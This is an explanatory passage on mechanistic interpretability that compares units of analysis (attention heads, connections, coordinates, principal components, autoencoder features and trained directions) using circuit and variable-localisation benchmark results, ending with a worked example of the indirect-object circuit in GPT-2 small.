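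On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, where lower is better. Gradient methods scored 0.38 when they selected whole components, such as heads, and 0.03 when they selected single connections between components. On hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the two methods that selected whole components scored 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than the 0.74 for random circuits.

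These results favour connections over whole components, but they aren't evidence against using heads as units. The benchmark puts whole components at a disadvantage because it counts every outgoing connection of each included component towards the circuit's size. The connections that did so well also start and end at heads and feed-forward sublayers.

The other part of the benchmark tests which unit holds a particular variable. A model that adds as people do would carry a 1 for "17+25" and nothing for "30+47". If some part of the model holds the carried digit, copying that part's value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the expected answer.

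Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to copy, mostly from the residual stream. Distributed alignment search trains a set of directions so that the swaps work. The other four methods copy the whole vector, or only selected coordinates, principal components (the directions of greatest variation) or sparse autoencoder features. The scores below are averages over layers.

| Variable and model | Trained directions | Coordinates | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
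|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct choice, Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions are generally better units than coordinates, and that autoencoder features are no better than "neurons". They use "neuron" to mean any coordinate of any vector inside the model. The ones they compared were mostly from the residual stream, so the comparison provides little evidence about feed-forward neurons.

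The trained directions also had an advantage, because their training optimised the quantity that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues say the directions' success is therefore not surprising. The autoencoders learned their features without using the task, although training was used to select which features to copy. The table still shows that an autoencoder's features need not correspond to a variable an analyst has in mind.

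For some variables, finding the right layer matters more than finding the right direction. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the answer token to multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, copying the whole vector worked 61% of the time on average across layers and 100% of the time in the best layer, compared with 97% for trained directions in their best layer. For the position of the correct choice, copying the whole vector reached only 77% in its best layer, compared with 93% for trained directions. The vector probably holds the position together with other information that should not be changed.

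*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team added nonlinear functions when training the directions, which raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 but did not improve the score for the carried digit.

Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible tool can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. The tool may compute the feature instead of locating it in the model. Applying the same tool to a network with random weights would be a useful control, because a high score there could only come from the tool.

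### Whether architectural parts are the real mechanisms

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues against using architectural parts as the parts of an explanation, on the grounds that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers. Neurons and heads take part in unrelated behaviours, and attention patterns can mislead. Some representations seem to span several layers, while work that edits single layers suggests that a layer is too coarse a unit.

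*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) repeats the objection and explains why the choice of parts matters. A good explanation identifies the parts responsible for a behaviour, which helps people change that behaviour. If a head does three unrelated jobs, removing it to stop one will disrupt the other two.

The objection is a convincing reason to go beyond heads, experts or layers, but a weaker reason not to start with them. A head that does three jobs still has a single attention pattern on any input, and an analyst can locate the head first and separate its jobs later. Evidence that attention patterns mislead counts mainly against treating a pattern as an explanation, a mistake an analyst can avoid by intervening on the head.

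Bushnaq and colleagues share the objection to architectural parts, but they also criticise methods that learn units from activations. These methods replace the network's own calculation with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or whether the explanation will hold on other kinds of text. The methods can also split one feature into several narrower ones, and how finely they split it may depend on the size of the dictionary.

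The results also depend on how one trains the tool. For example, the share of dead features in a dictionary can vary greatly with its starting point and optimiser. Two analysts with the same model may disagree on which direction represents "the position of the repeated name" unless they use the same dictionary, but they will always agree on which weights make up head 8.10 (head 10 of layer 8, counting from 0).

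VPD avoids part of the problem by dividing up the weights themselves, but its components also come from a training process. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling them the network's true mechanisms assumes that real networks have such mechanisms.

Until analysts can check learned units against something independent, it makes sense to use architectural units to locate a behaviour and learned directions to describe it. If a direction comes from a known head, an analyst can at least remove that head and see whether the predicted change occurs.

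### From layer to head to direction

In the indirect-object task, for example, an analyst might want to know how information about the repeated "John" reaches the final "to" in GPT-2 small.

**Layers.** The analyst could replace the output of one attention sublayer at a time at the token "to" with its output for a sentence in which the names swap roles. This takes 12 runs. The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so these layers should stand out. The later layers that contain the name movers should stand out too, but those heads read from "Mary", not from the repeated "John".

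**Heads.** Layers 7 and 8 have 24 heads between them. Path patching picks out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

A learned tool can also help with this step. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a small autoencoder on head outputs from ten sentences, half of them altered so that they had no correct answer. They then looked for heads where many of the most active features appeared only in the answerable sentences. The process took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and matched the known circuit better than three earlier search methods. But the known circuit is incomplete, so a perfect match would not mean the method had found every relevant head.

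**Directions.** Wang and colleagues found that the four heads carry both the position of the repeated name and its identity. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate these two signals using sentences with the names, their positions, or both exchanged. They predicted the score gap between the names as a linear function of the two signals, then swapped parts of the heads' outputs and measured the mean squared error of the prediction.

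| Unit | Error for position | Error for identity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Selected coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Trained directions | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The best division into whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. Trained directions reduced the error by 10% for position and 26% for identity. Heads are therefore a reasonable unit for the position signal, but the identity signal probably shares head 8.10 with other information or extends into other heads.

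The predictions are still rough. Even the smallest error, 2.08, corresponds to a typical mistake of about 1.4 in a score gap that averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Smaller units may not improve the predictions much more if the account is too simple, for example because it wrongly assumes that the two signals add together.

The benchmark's private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in its training data, so the directions have to work for unfamiliar words. But the sentences are all of the same kind. An analyst would have to examine the four heads on a much broader collection to find out whether they carry these signals in ordinary text or do something else there.
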